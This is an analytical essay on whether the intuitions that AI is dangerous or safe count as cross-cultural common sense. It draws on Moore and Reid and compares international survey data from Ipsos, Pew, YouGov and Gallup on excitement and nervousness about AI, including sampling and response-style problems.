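# Do People in Different Cultures Agree That AI Is Dangerous?

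## The two intuitions and what would make either one common sense

According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a yearly international poll, whether people feel positive or sceptical about artificial intelligence (AI) depends on where they live. Most respondents in China say that products using AI excite them, while most in Canada say such products make them nervous.

People disagree about whether AI could one day escape human control and kill humanity or permanently strip it of power. Well-known people on both sides treat the answer as obvious to any sensible person, and most people who argue about it write as though geography were irrelevant. If the answer were obvious to everyone, one would expect people in Chengdu and Toronto to agree on it.

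The worry is about as old as the computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing lectured on it in 1951. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that the signatories include the three most cited living scientists in the field, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Those two shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun, who thinks the fear is nonsense. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Effective Altruism, a philosophical movement preoccupied with the risks of AI, made mainstream headlines in September 2026 after a viral post by Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.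 Coxon wrote that employees there sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

### What each side finds obvious

Two propositions are at work, and it helps to fix their wording.

- *The danger intuition*: agents much smarter than humans would be dangerous to us.
- *The safety intuition*: AI is no serious threat to humanity, and claims to the contrary are far-fetched.

Either one counts as an intuition only when a person judges it true straight off, without argument.

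The computer scientist Stuart Russell is a good example of someone with the danger intuition. In a podcast interview, *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, he remarks that "it doesn't take a genius" to see that you might have a problem if you make something smarter than you. His Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* opens with the same thought and adds that gorillas, had they accidentally created humans, would probably regret it by now. Russell starts with this intuition but also gives reasons for it, such as that a machine may become very good at achieving something other than what we want.

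Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, appeals more strongly to obviousness. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) tells people who share his fears to speak up while remembering how "straightforward and sensible and widely supported" the key elements are. One reader objected that listeners dislike it when a speaker treats a contested belief as obvious, because they start to wonder whether he takes them for idiots. Soares replied that nobody should fake it, but he maintained that people are building machine superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is "just pretty crazy on its face". Another reader, who does not believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, suggested treating a milder claim as obvious, that a real threat exists and society should do more about it.

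LeCun speaks for the safety intuition. In 2023 he called talk of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" and the idea of an AI takeover a "projection of human nature on machines" (Digital Trends, *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*). He still held this view in October 2026, when he said at a press event in Seoul that AI taking over the world is only science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The investor Marc Andreessen similarly wrote in a manifesto that AI is a machine and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

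The danger intuition is about what smarter agents would be like if they existed, while the safety intuition is about AI in the actual world, so anyone who thinks that nobody will build such agents can hold both. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport comes close to this position. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody has any idea how to make a superintelligent machine or knows whether one is possible, but he does not argue that such a machine would be harmless.

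### The Moorean shift

An intuition can do more than start a discussion. A person can also use it to throw out somebody else's argument, and the standard model for doing so comes from the English philosopher G. E. Moore. In "Proof of an External World", a lecture from 1939, Moore set out to prove that things exist outside our minds. He held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", held up the other and said "here is another", and concluded that at least two such things exist. A sceptic has a ready answer:

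1. If Moore cannot rule out that he is dreaming, he does not know that he has hands.
2. Moore cannot rule out that he is dreaming.
3. So Moore does not know that he has hands.

Moore answered arguments of this kind by reasoning in the opposite direction. He reasoned that he does know he has hands, so at least one of the sceptic's premises is false, even if he cannot yet say which. Both directions of reasoning are logically valid, so the choice between them depends on whether it is more credible that the premises are all true or that Moore knows he has hands. Philosophers call it the Moorean shift when someone rejects a premise of an argument because the conclusion is less credible than the denial of that premise.

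Now take an argument for doom. *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on work by the philosopher Herman Cappelen and colleagues, restates theirs in two premises, with a horizon of a few thousand years:

1. AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. So AI systems will destroy humanity.

Someone with the safety intuition can look at the last line, find it incredible, and infer that something above it is wrong. The move has a price, though, and a little probability theory shows how much. If two premises together entail a conclusion, the probability that the conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false:

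P(not 3) ≤ P(not 1) + P(not 2)

If someone is 99 per cent sure that AI will not destroy humanity, their doubts about the two premises must therefore add up to at least 99 per cent, so they must give at least one premise a 49.5 per cent chance or more of being false. Sceptics differ over which premise they doubt. Newport doubts that AI will keep improving, though the need for many more inventions gives little reason to doubt this over a few thousand years. LeCun expects computers to become more intelligent than humans, if only after many years, so he must doubt that their power would lead to destruction. 21st Century Chronicle reported him saying that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it".

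Longer arguments make the shift more tempting. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk given at a web conference in Zagreb, breaks the case for an intelligence explosion into six premises, starting with the existence of thinking minds, and gives "disaster!" as the result of accepting them all. A listener who gave each premise a 90 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all six only about a 53 per cent chance of being true. So a listener can rationally find each premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. A commenter on the essayist Richard Hanania's website quotes a blunter version of the same complaint, that people who fear AI pile assumption on assumption until they are "way beyond the land of experience or plausibility".

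Many critics who sound like Moore are actually objecting to particular premises. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which premise he denied, Caplan answered point by point. In *So Far*, he agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice" and that an AI need not hate people to hurt them, but he sees no reason to think a rapid jump in capability is plausible. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, goes through Hinton's reasoning (we know how the brain works, we can copy it in silicon, the copies can pool what they learn) and tells Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that none of the steps is credible. Such objections depend on evidence, which can change. Caplan wrote in 2016 that he would be grateful to see self-driving cars within ten years, and in 2026 Newport lists cars that drive themselves through crowded cities among existing AI systems.

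A pure Moorean shift gives the other side no such reasoning to argue against, which seems to be what bothers Bengio. He writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that many of the "no worry" arguments he meets are intuitions of people who feel certain, with no convincing chain of reasoning behind them. Because the stakes are so high, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

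People with the danger intuition can use the same shift. Andreessen's argument in the toaster remark is that a machine is not alive, so it has no goals and therefore no wish to kill anyone. They can reply that a thing far smarter than us would plainly be dangerous, so Andreessen has gone wrong somewhere. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the intuition is about *agents* and Andreessen denies that AI will ever be one. It has more force against people who accept that AI will be an agent but argue that it won't be dangerous. Soares complains that his own community gets lost in questions such as whether AI might go fine because we all live in a simulation anyway. He wants its members to go back to how reckless the situation looks at first sight, much as Moore appealed to his hands.

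### Reid's mark and Moore's certainty

LeCun finds one thing ridiculous, Soares finds another crazy, and neither has a reason to defer to a reaction he does not share. Wide agreement could support one side over the other. If nearly everyone in every culture found the same thing obvious, the few who disagreed would need to explain why. If the judgement varies between countries, people may be getting it from local films, newspapers or economic fortunes rather than from anything about AI. It is debatable whether an appeal to common sense strictly needs universal agreement, but such agreement would clearly strengthen it.

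The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid worked out the classic version of this idea in 1785. His first principles are beliefs that support other beliefs and need no support themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that they are "no sooner understood than they are believed" and have "the consent of ages and nations, of the learned and unlearned". Reid gives that consent great authority because on such matters "every man is a competent judge". In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, he writes that agreement carries weight "unless we can show some prejudice, as universal as the consent is", that might have caused it.

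Neither intuition easily meets this standard. Neither can claim the consent of ages, because hardly anyone before Turing's day had thought about machines smarter than people. The consent of nations can be checked by asking people. The two intuitions differ in how competent ordinary people are to judge them. Anybody who has dealt with a cleverer rival has some standing to judge what smarter agents might do to us. But the safety intuition includes a technical forecast about whether engineers will build such agents and keep control of them. Three winners of the same Turing Award disagree about that forecast, so it is hard to see how everyone could be a competent judge of it.

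Reid's condition about prejudice also matters. LeCun attributes the idea of an AI takeover to people projecting human nature onto machines, which is the kind of explanation Reid had in mind. If all humans project, they could all be afraid and all be wrong. A believer in the danger can explain the safety intuition in a similar way, for instance by saying that people everywhere discount disasters that have never happened.

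Moore emphasized certainty more than agreement. In "A Defence of Common Sense" (1925), he began with a list of truisms: that he has a living human body, that it was born at some time in the past, that it has never been far from the surface of the earth, and that the earth had existed for many years before his birth. He claimed to know each of these with certainty, though he admitted that he could not say how he knew them. He added that very many other people know the corresponding things about themselves, but he did not infer the truisms from this agreement. He thought a truism should prevail over a philosopher's premise because the truism is more certain.

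Moore's account requires no poll, but an intuition about AI would need the kind of certainty people have about their hands, and neither intuition comes near it. Russell says "might". Soares describes allies who differ over whether the chance that AI kills us is about 25 per cent or above 90. LeCun sounds certain, but Hinton and Bengio know the same field and disagree with him, whereas nobody who sees Moore's raised hand denies that it is there. So anyone who wants to treat either intuition as a common-sense datum (a belief that people hold so widely and firmly that they take any argument against it to refute itself) does better to rely on Reid, on whose account it matters a good deal what people in other countries think.

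### Three claims that are easy to run together

What people in other countries think about *what*, though? At least three claims go by the name of "AI is dangerous" or its opposite:

- (a) Today's AI does more good than harm.
- (b) AI will probably escape human control.
- (c) If people built agents smarter than humans, those agents would be dangerous.

The danger intuition is claim (c), the conditional danger claim. It leaves open whether anyone will build such agents or manage to control them. It is also much weaker than what some of its supporters believe. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but a person can find it obvious that such agents would be dangerous without finding it obvious that they would cause extinction.

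A pharmacist in Hangzhou who checks drug interactions with a chatbot might think that AI has done her customers and most other people more good than harm, which is (a). She might also think that machines able to out-think every human at everything would be dangerous, which is (c). These views are consistent because (a) concerns tools like her chatbot and (c) concerns machines that don't exist. Even Yudkowsky (2023), who predicts in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* that AI will kill everyone on Earth, says that if he could write the laws freely he might exempt systems trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology.

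The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus combines the claims differently. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he says that AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks, but he dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". So someone can worry about today's products without believing (b). Rejecting (b) doesn't amount to the safety intuition either. Bensinger and colleagues report that Hinton once put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10 per cent, though he has also said more than 50. Someone who held the lower estimate would deny that the disaster is probable but still call the threat serious.

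The contrast between China and Canada comes from asking whether AI products excite people or make them nervous. That question bears only on (a), and only loosely, since Ipsos finds that in many cases the same people feel both. An excited respondent in Chengdu may still agree with Russell about (c), and a nervous one in Toronto may be thinking about her job.

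## International surveys of hope and worry about AI

Most evidence on how countries differ over AI comes from *general attitude questions*, which ask how people feel about AI products or AI's overall effects, but not about AI that escapes human control. People who contrast a hopeful East with a fearful West usually rely on these questions, but the answers are more mixed than that contrast suggests.

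For its 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April. It asked them whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited", that such products make them nervous, and that the products have more benefits than drawbacks. These are separate statements, so a person can agree with all three.

### Excitement divides the regions more than nervousness does

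Ipsos' *AI in Asia* (2026) has figures for individual countries in Asia and the Pacific, and Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) has the regional averages.

| 2026 | Excited (%) | Nervous (%) | Both, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79 | 63 | 42 |
| Thailand | 77 | 61 | 38 |
| Malaysia | 71 | 53 | 24 |
| Singapore | 61 | 58 | 19 |
| New Zealand | 40 | 65 | 5 |
| Australia | 36 | 67 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific average | 64 | 52 | 16 |
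| Latin America average | 56 | 47 | 3 |
| Europe average | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| North America average | 29 | 65 | 0 |

The last column is calculated from the survey percentages. If 79 per cent of Indians are excited and 63 per cent are nervous, the two groups add up to 142 per cent, so at least 42 per cent must be both. The true overlap could be as large as the smaller group.

The familiar contrast between Asia and the West holds up well for excitement about AI but mostly disappears for nervousness. China (83 per cent), Indonesia (76) and South Korea (74) rank near the top for excitement, along with India and Thailand, and the Asia-Pacific average is more than double the North American one. People in Asia and the Pacific are about as nervous as Europeans, and North America stands out from both.

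Some of the Asia-Pacific nervousness comes from Australia and New Zealand, which Ipsos counts in the region. But if the regional figure is a plain average of the ten countries that Ipsos discusses, the other eight still average a little under 50 per cent nervous and about 70 per cent excited.

India is the best single counterexample to the idea that hopeful countries are unworried. Indians are far more excited about AI than North Americans but almost as nervous. The two-point difference in nervousness is smaller than the 3.5-point margin of error Ipsos gives for even a sample of 1,000. Less hopeful countries aren't always more worried, either. Germans are about as unlikely as Chinese people to say that AI products make them nervous. The Japanese are the least excited people in Asia and also close to the least nervous anywhere, so this survey doesn't support using Japan as an example of a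 country that loves AI.

Countries divide on the third statement, about benefits and drawbacks, much as they do on excitement. In the 2024 wave, 83 per cent of respondents in China, 80 in Indonesia and 77 in Thailand saw more benefits than drawbacks, against 40 per cent in Canada, 39 in the United States and 36 in the Netherlands, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025). In 2026 most people in China, India, Indonesia and Thailand still saw more benefits, while Australians and New Zealanders were far less likely to agree.

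Some of the publics most excited about AI have also been among the most likely to expect it to take their jobs. In South Korea, where 74 per cent are excited, 55 per cent expect AI to make the job market worse and only 14 per cent expect it to make the job market better. Ipsos' *AI is making the world and most Asian markets nervous* reports that in 2023, 69 per cent of workers in Thailand and 62 per cent in both Malaysia and Indonesia expected AI to replace their current job, compared with an average of 36 per cent across 31 countries. In 2026, only 23 per cent of workers in Australia and New Zealand, where the public is gloomier about AI, expected the same.

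People can also be excited about AI without fully trusting it. In China, 79 per cent of respondents told Ipsos that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share in the region. Australia had the lowest, at 52 per cent.

### When people must say which feeling is stronger

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks respondents to weigh their excitement about AI against their concern. It asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel", and respondents can answer that they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

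*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports survey results from 25 countries. Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. Outside the United States, it interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and face to face in ten, and used a mixed-method, mainly online panel in Australia. The percentages below come from Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), which also lists the share who gave no answer.

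| 2025 | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 2 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 1 |
| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

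Pew did not survey people in China, although it asked respondents in other countries whether they trusted China to regulate AI. The survey therefore neither supports nor challenges the view that people in China are exceptionally hopeful about AI.

People who are mainly excited about AI are not the largest group in any of the 25 countries, and their highest share is 29 per cent, in Israel. In 15 countries, the largest group is equally concerned and excited. The median shares across the countries are 34 per cent mainly concerned, 42 per cent equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent mainly excited.

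The Ipsos and Pew results for India do not contradict each other, although Ipsos found 79 per cent of Indians excited about AI and Pew found only 16 per cent mainly excited. The Ipsos figure includes everyone who feels some excitement, while Pew's includes only those who feel more excited than concerned. Much of the gap comes from people who are both excited and nervous, who make up between 42 and 63 per cent of Indians going by the Ipsos figures. That leaves between 16 and 37 per cent who are excited without being nervous, and at most 21 per cent who are nervous without being excited. Pew's 16 per cent mainly excited and 19 per cent mainly concerned fall within those ranges, though the match may be partly luck, since the pollsters reached different sorts of Indians.

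India's low level of concern also needs careful interpretation because a quarter of Indians didn't answer when Pew asked how they felt about AI in daily life. When asked how much they had heard about AI, 35 per cent said they had heard nothing and another 19 per cent didn't answer. Among Indians who did say how they felt, about 26 per cent were mainly concerned, compared with 19 per cent of the full sample. The higher figure is still only about half the American one, but it puts India close to Japan and Germany instead of South Korea.

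Indonesians are among the people most excited about AI in the world in the Ipsos poll, but Pew found only 14 per cent of them mainly excited, slightly below the median country. Pew also found that a larger share of people were mainly concerned in Indonesia than in Germany or Japan. Pew interviewed a national sample of Indonesians in person. Ipsos works mainly online there, and its notes to the 2023 wave warn that its Indonesian sample is more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

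Concern about AI does not divide along East-West lines in Pew's results. The countries where about half of adults are mainly concerned are the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. South Korea, India and Israel have the smallest shares of mainly concerned adults, followed by Nigeria (24 per cent), Turkey (26), Japan and Germany. The share is 31 per cent in both Kenya and Sweden.

National figures also average over large differences of opinion within countries. In Greece, Poushter and colleagues found that 59 per cent of adults aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18 per cent of those under 35. In Japan the corresponding figures were 38 and 14 per cent. The 41-point gap in Greece is wider than the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea, the largest between any two countries surveyed. Young Greeks' answers are closer to those of young Japanese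 people than to those of older Greeks, so claims about what "the Greeks" think about AI call for caution.

### The Anglosphere

The division among Western countries is more persistent. In August 2025 the British polling company YouGov surveyed nine of them, comparing four English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) with five in Western Europe (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). It asked people about their overall attitude to AI, whether they expect more benefits or more drawbacks, and what effect AI has had so far in 17 areas of life.

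The English-speaking countries were consistently more negative. In these countries, 25 to 28 per cent of people expected the benefits of AI to outweigh the drawbacks, and 31 to 36 per cent expected the reverse. In Western Europe, 14 to 27 per cent expected more drawbacks than benefits. Spaniards were the most positive, with 49 per cent expecting more benefits. Of the Spaniards, 37 per cent described their attitude as positive and 21 per cent as negative, compared with 25 per cent positive and 38 or 39 per cent negative among Britons and Americans.

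The public in all nine countries thinks that AI has been good for healthcare and bad for news, romance and national democracy. In every country, the most common view is that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, though at least two thirds of workers are not worried about their current job. The countries differ on how AI has already affected job security. YouGov's net score, the share who see a positive effect minus the share who see a negative one, is minus 56 in Britain, plus 6 in Italy and plus 10 in Spain. For creative culture, the score is minus 25 in Britain and plus 30 in Spain.

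Ipsos finds the same pattern across more countries. In 2023 it reported that nervousness was highest in all the predominantly English-speaking countries of its survey and lowest in Japan, South Korea and Eastern Europe. In 2026 the share of people who are nervous is between 65 and 67 per cent in Australia, in New Zealand and in the North American average. It therefore makes sense to treat the *Anglosphere*, the mainly English-speaking countries (here the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland), as a separate group. Much of the worry about AI that is described as Western is found in the Anglosphere, so a comparison of "the West" with Asia that includes only Americans as Westerners will exaggerate the difference.

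Pew's results fit this pattern less well. Americans, Australians and Canadians are among the most concerned, but so are Italians, Brazilians and Greeks, while Britons are level with Spaniards and Argentinians at 39 per cent. The results for Italy are the hardest to reconcile. Half of Italians told Pew that they were mainly concerned, whereas YouGov's Italian respondents were fairly relaxed. The pollsters asked different questions, and Pew reached Italians by telephone while YouGov used an online panel. Age could matter too, since 58 per cent of Italians aged 50 and over in Pew's sample were mainly concerned, against 34 per cent of those under 35.

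Even in Pew's data, the English-speaking countries stand out more clearly among young adults. Poushter and colleagues break down the results by age for 19 countries where older people are significantly more concerned than younger ones. Among adults under 35 in those countries, the most concerned are Americans (47 per cent), Australians (42) and Canadians (36). The figure is 20 per cent in Germany and 14 per cent in Israel and Japan. In most of these countries the young are much less concerned than the old, but in the United States the gap is only seven points. YouGov found a similar pattern when it asked about careers. Between 40 and 49 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 in the English-speaking countries worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 23 to 38 per cent in Western Europe.

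### Help or harm in the next 20 years

The surveys with the widest reach predate the current wave of chatbots. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, commissioned the World Risk Poll from the polling company Gallup, which interviewed people by telephone or in person. Interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country in the next 20 years. This is still a question about general attitudes, but it is a little closer to the danger intuition than the Ipsos items because it concerns machines that decide for themselves and covers the next two decades, although it doesn't describe the machines as smarter than people.

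Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020), in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, analysed the 2019 round, which surveyed 154,195 people in 142 countries between May 2019 and January 2020, with at least 1,000 in each country. In East Asia, 59 per cent expected AI to mostly help and 11 per cent expected it to mostly harm. In North America, 41 per cent expected help and 47 per cent expected harm. China was the outlier, with only 9 per cent expecting harm.

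The other regions complicate the division between East and West, for which these numbers look like the strongest evidence and are widely cited. Latin Americans were the most pessimistic, with 49 per cent expecting harm and 26 per cent help, yet in the 2026 Ipsos poll Latin America is well above Europe on excitement and has the lowest average nervousness of the four regions. South Asians split almost evenly (33 per cent expected harm and 31 per cent help), so East Asia's optimism did not extend to Asia as a whole.

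Gallup repeated the question in 2021 with 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), the worldwide totals had hardly changed since 2019. The share who expected AI to help went from 40 to 39 per cent, and the share who expected harm from 30 to 28 per cent. East Asia was again by far the most optimistic region, with 57 per cent expecting help and 13 per cent harm. Figures for other regions shifted a good deal. The share of North Americans who expected harm fell from 47 to 34 per cent. In 2019 more Africans had expected help than harm, but in 2021 more people expected harm than help in every part of Africa, and in Eastern Africa 51 per cent expected harm.

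Part of this change probably comes from the answer options. In 2019 between 12 and 21 per cent of people in each region answered "neither". In 2021 only 2 per cent worldwide gave that answer, while 22 per cent said they had no opinion, a category that does not appear in the published results for 2019. In North America the shares expecting help and expecting harm both fell, which is consistent with people from both groups moving to "no opinion". Such moves can't explain why Africans changed from mostly hopeful to mostly fearful, however, and so large a reversal in two years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

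The 2021 ranking of countries is more instructive than the regional averages. Lloyd's Register Foundation lists the ten countries where "mostly help" beat "mostly harm" by the widest margin:

- South Korea (by 55 points), Japan (49) and China (43)
- Finland (48), Sweden (44), Germany (39), Norway (38), Estonia (37), Denmark (36) and Iceland (34)

Seven of the ten are in northern Europe, and Finns and Swedes rank ahead of Chinese people. The United States is far behind, with 32 per cent expecting AI to help and 34 per cent expecting harm. The Japanese look optimistic in this survey. They rank second in the world on whether AI will help their country, even though few of them say that AI products excite them. People can expect a technology to be useful without feeling much about it, so writers who cite only one of these results can make the Japanese seem either optimistic or unenthusiastic.

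Australia and New Zealand also looked different in 2021, when 43 per cent of people there expected AI to help and 26 per cent expected harm, a more favourable balance than in Southern or Eastern Europe. By 2026, their publics were among the most nervous that Ipsos surveyed. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but pessimism about AI across the Anglosphere may be more recent than it seems.

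The same 2021 poll asked whether people would feel safe in a car without a human driver. Worldwide, 27 per cent said yes and 65 per cent said no. The share who said yes did not exceed 45 per cent in any country or territory. Most South Koreans and Finns who expected artificial intelligence to help their countries still did not say they would feel safe in a driverless car.

### The jump after 2022

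All this variation between countries sits on top of a large change over time, most of which happened at once. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) sets out the Ipsos averages by year. In the 2022 report, 39 per cent of respondents said AI products made them nervous. The figure for 2023 was 52 per cent, followed by 50 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. (Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) puts the last figure at 53.)

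The list of countries changes from year to year, which could produce a false trend, but Ipsos found an average rise of 12 points across the 24 countries included in both of the first two waves. It collected the answers for the 2022 report in December 2021 and those for the next one in May and June 2023. Ipsos attributes the sudden rise to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and says attitudes haven't shifted much since.

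Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows the same jump in the United States. The share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, then rose to 52 per cent in 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, most recently in June 2026. The increase came largely from people who had been equally concerned and excited, whose share fell from 46 to 36 per cent between 2022 and 2023, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 15 to 10 per cent. Two pollsters using different questions and samples found a jump of similar size over the same period, so it is unlikely to be an accident of either method.

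A change of 12 points in 18 months is nearly as large as the 15-point difference in nervousness between Europe and North America in 2026. News and experience can change these feelings quickly without any change in culture, so the feelings are unlikely to be first principles in Reid's sense. But the intuition that AI is dangerous might have stayed the same even as nervousness about AI products rose.

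People became more nervous about AI and more convinced of its usefulness over the same few years. According to Stanford HAI, the average share of respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52 per cent in the 2022 report to 59 per cent in 2025, with gains of 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. That share may now be falling, as people in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026 had become less likely to see more benefits than drawbacks.

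Opinion has also shifted sharply in some countries while the global averages have stayed steady. Nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country that year, while excitement rose by only two. In Australia, the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, found in 2026 that 64 per cent of people thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up 12 points from 2024. Worry can also become more important to people without becoming more common. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

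Better data are coming from Gallup, which is asking people in more than 140 countries in 2026 about their awareness of AI, their use of it and their attitudes to it. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho (2026) explain that the questions are hard to write because awareness of AI varies so much that wording people in one country find easy and relevant may confuse people in another.

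## Can answers from different countries be compared?

A poll could show a gap between shopkeepers in Jaipur and Osaka even if they feel the same about AI. The pollster may reach only the better-off shopkeepers in one city. Shopkeepers in one city may be more inclined to agree with what a stranger puts to them, or a translator may have picked a milder word for "nervous". In some countries, people may think it wiser not to criticise a technology that their government promotes. These distortions don't all shift the results in the same direction.

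### Whom the pollsters reach

Ipsos polls most countries online and discloses where this makes its samples less representative. In the notes to the survey *Citizens of 30 Countries Assess Threats and Engagement in International Affairs*, Bricker (2023) counts 16 national samples as representative of adults under 75, including those from Japan, South Korea, Germany, Britain and the United States. Another 13 samples, including those from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Brazil, Mexico, Ireland and New Zealand, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population and reflect its more "connected" part. In India, Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 people face to face and 400 online, all urban residents from the upper and middle social classes. The survey did not cover China.

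People who are online more, or who have heard more about AI, tend to be more positive about it. In Greece, Poushter and colleagues found that 20 per cent of people who are online almost constantly are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52 per cent of those who go online less. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39 per cent were mainly excited, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little. A sample of connected people should therefore make a country's population look more hopeful than it is, so Ipsos probably overstates excitement in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Such a sample should make New Zealanders look more hopeful too, yet 65 per cent of them say that AI products make them nervous.

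India shows how much the sample can matter. Pew interviewed a national sample in person, and only 46 per cent had heard even a little about AI. In 2026, 79 per cent of Ipsos's Indian respondents said AI products excite them, but given Pew's result, that figure is very unlikely to hold for the whole country. A broader sample wouldn't necessarily show more worry, though, because many of the people it added would have no opinion.

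Ipsos' figures for India also change sharply between years. Ipsos (2025) found 65 per cent of Indians excited and 66 per cent nervous, and excitement rose 14 points the following year. According to the technical note that Agency Reporter reprinted, Ipsos ran the Indian part of the 2025 wave on a separate platform, called IndiaBus. A change in the mix of people on such a platform could shift the figures as easily as a change in national opinion.

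Sampling should cause fewer problems in Japan and South Korea, where Ipsos considers its samples representative and Pew telephoned people across the country. The South Korean results are consistent, with 83 per cent of Pew's respondents at least as excited as concerned and 74 per cent of Ipsos' excited. The Japanese results seem to clash, because 71 per cent of Pew's respondents were at least as excited as concerned, but Ipsos finds the Japanese the least excited people in Asia. The age limit of 74 in the Ipsos sample can't explain this, because older Japanese people worry more and leaving some of them out should raise excitement. The difference is more likely to come from the answer options, and specifically from what people mean when they choose the middle one.

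Pew's methods also differ between countries. Most of its American and Australian respondents answered on a screen, and people tend to give more agreeable answers to a live interviewer. That may explain a little of the concern in those two countries, but in telephone surveys Pew found nearly as much concern in Canada and as much in Italy.

### Habits of agreeing

A *response style* is a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, such as agreeing with most statements, choosing the ends of a scale or keeping to the middle. The habit of agreeing matters most for Ipsos, which asks people whether they agree with statements. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing's summary of her study of 26 countries, reports that northern and western Europeans agree less readily and disagree more readily than others, while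 southern Europeans and most Latin Americans do the reverse. Agreeing is also more common where people are more collectivist and more accepting of unequal power. One might therefore expect the habit to be common in India and Southeast Asia, though this is predicted from cultural traits, not measured.

Bricker's figures hint that the prediction is right for India. Ipsos asked how worried people were about AI in weapons, hacking, deepfakes and surveillance. Indians were the least worried of the 30 publics about all four, with 54 to 56 per cent worried about each. Yet 81 per cent of Indians agreed that the digital revolution will "undermine and destroy" the world's democratic freedoms, the highest share of any public. Fewer than half of Japanese and South Korean respondents agreed. This isn't proof, because the topics differ, but it would be odd for the least worried public to be the most likely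 to expect the end of democratic freedom unless many respondents were simply agreeing with the statement. Indonesians did not show this pattern. They were the most worried, or tied for the most worried, about all four uses of AI, but slightly less likely than average to agree with the statement about democratic freedoms, so it would be wrong to assume that people across Asia share one response style.

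A little algebra shows what agreeing would do to the Ipsos results. Suppose that a share *y* of a country's respondents agree with any statement at all. Among the rest, a share *E* are excited about AI products and a share *N* are nervous. Ipsos will then record:

excited = y + (1 − y)E

nervous = y + (1 − y)N

excited − nervous = (1 − y)(E − N)

Subtracting agreement with a statement against a thing from agreement with a statement for it removes the effect of habitual agreeing, except that the difference comes out somewhat smaller than it really is. Questionnaires with *balanced items* rely on this and contain as many statements against a thing as for it. The two Ipsos statements form a small balanced pair. In 2026, excitement minus nervousness averaged plus 12 points in Asia-Pacific, plus 9 in Latin America, minus 11 in Europe and minus 36 in North America. The habit of agreeing can shrink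 these differences but never reverse them, so it can't by itself make a mainly nervous region look mainly excited.

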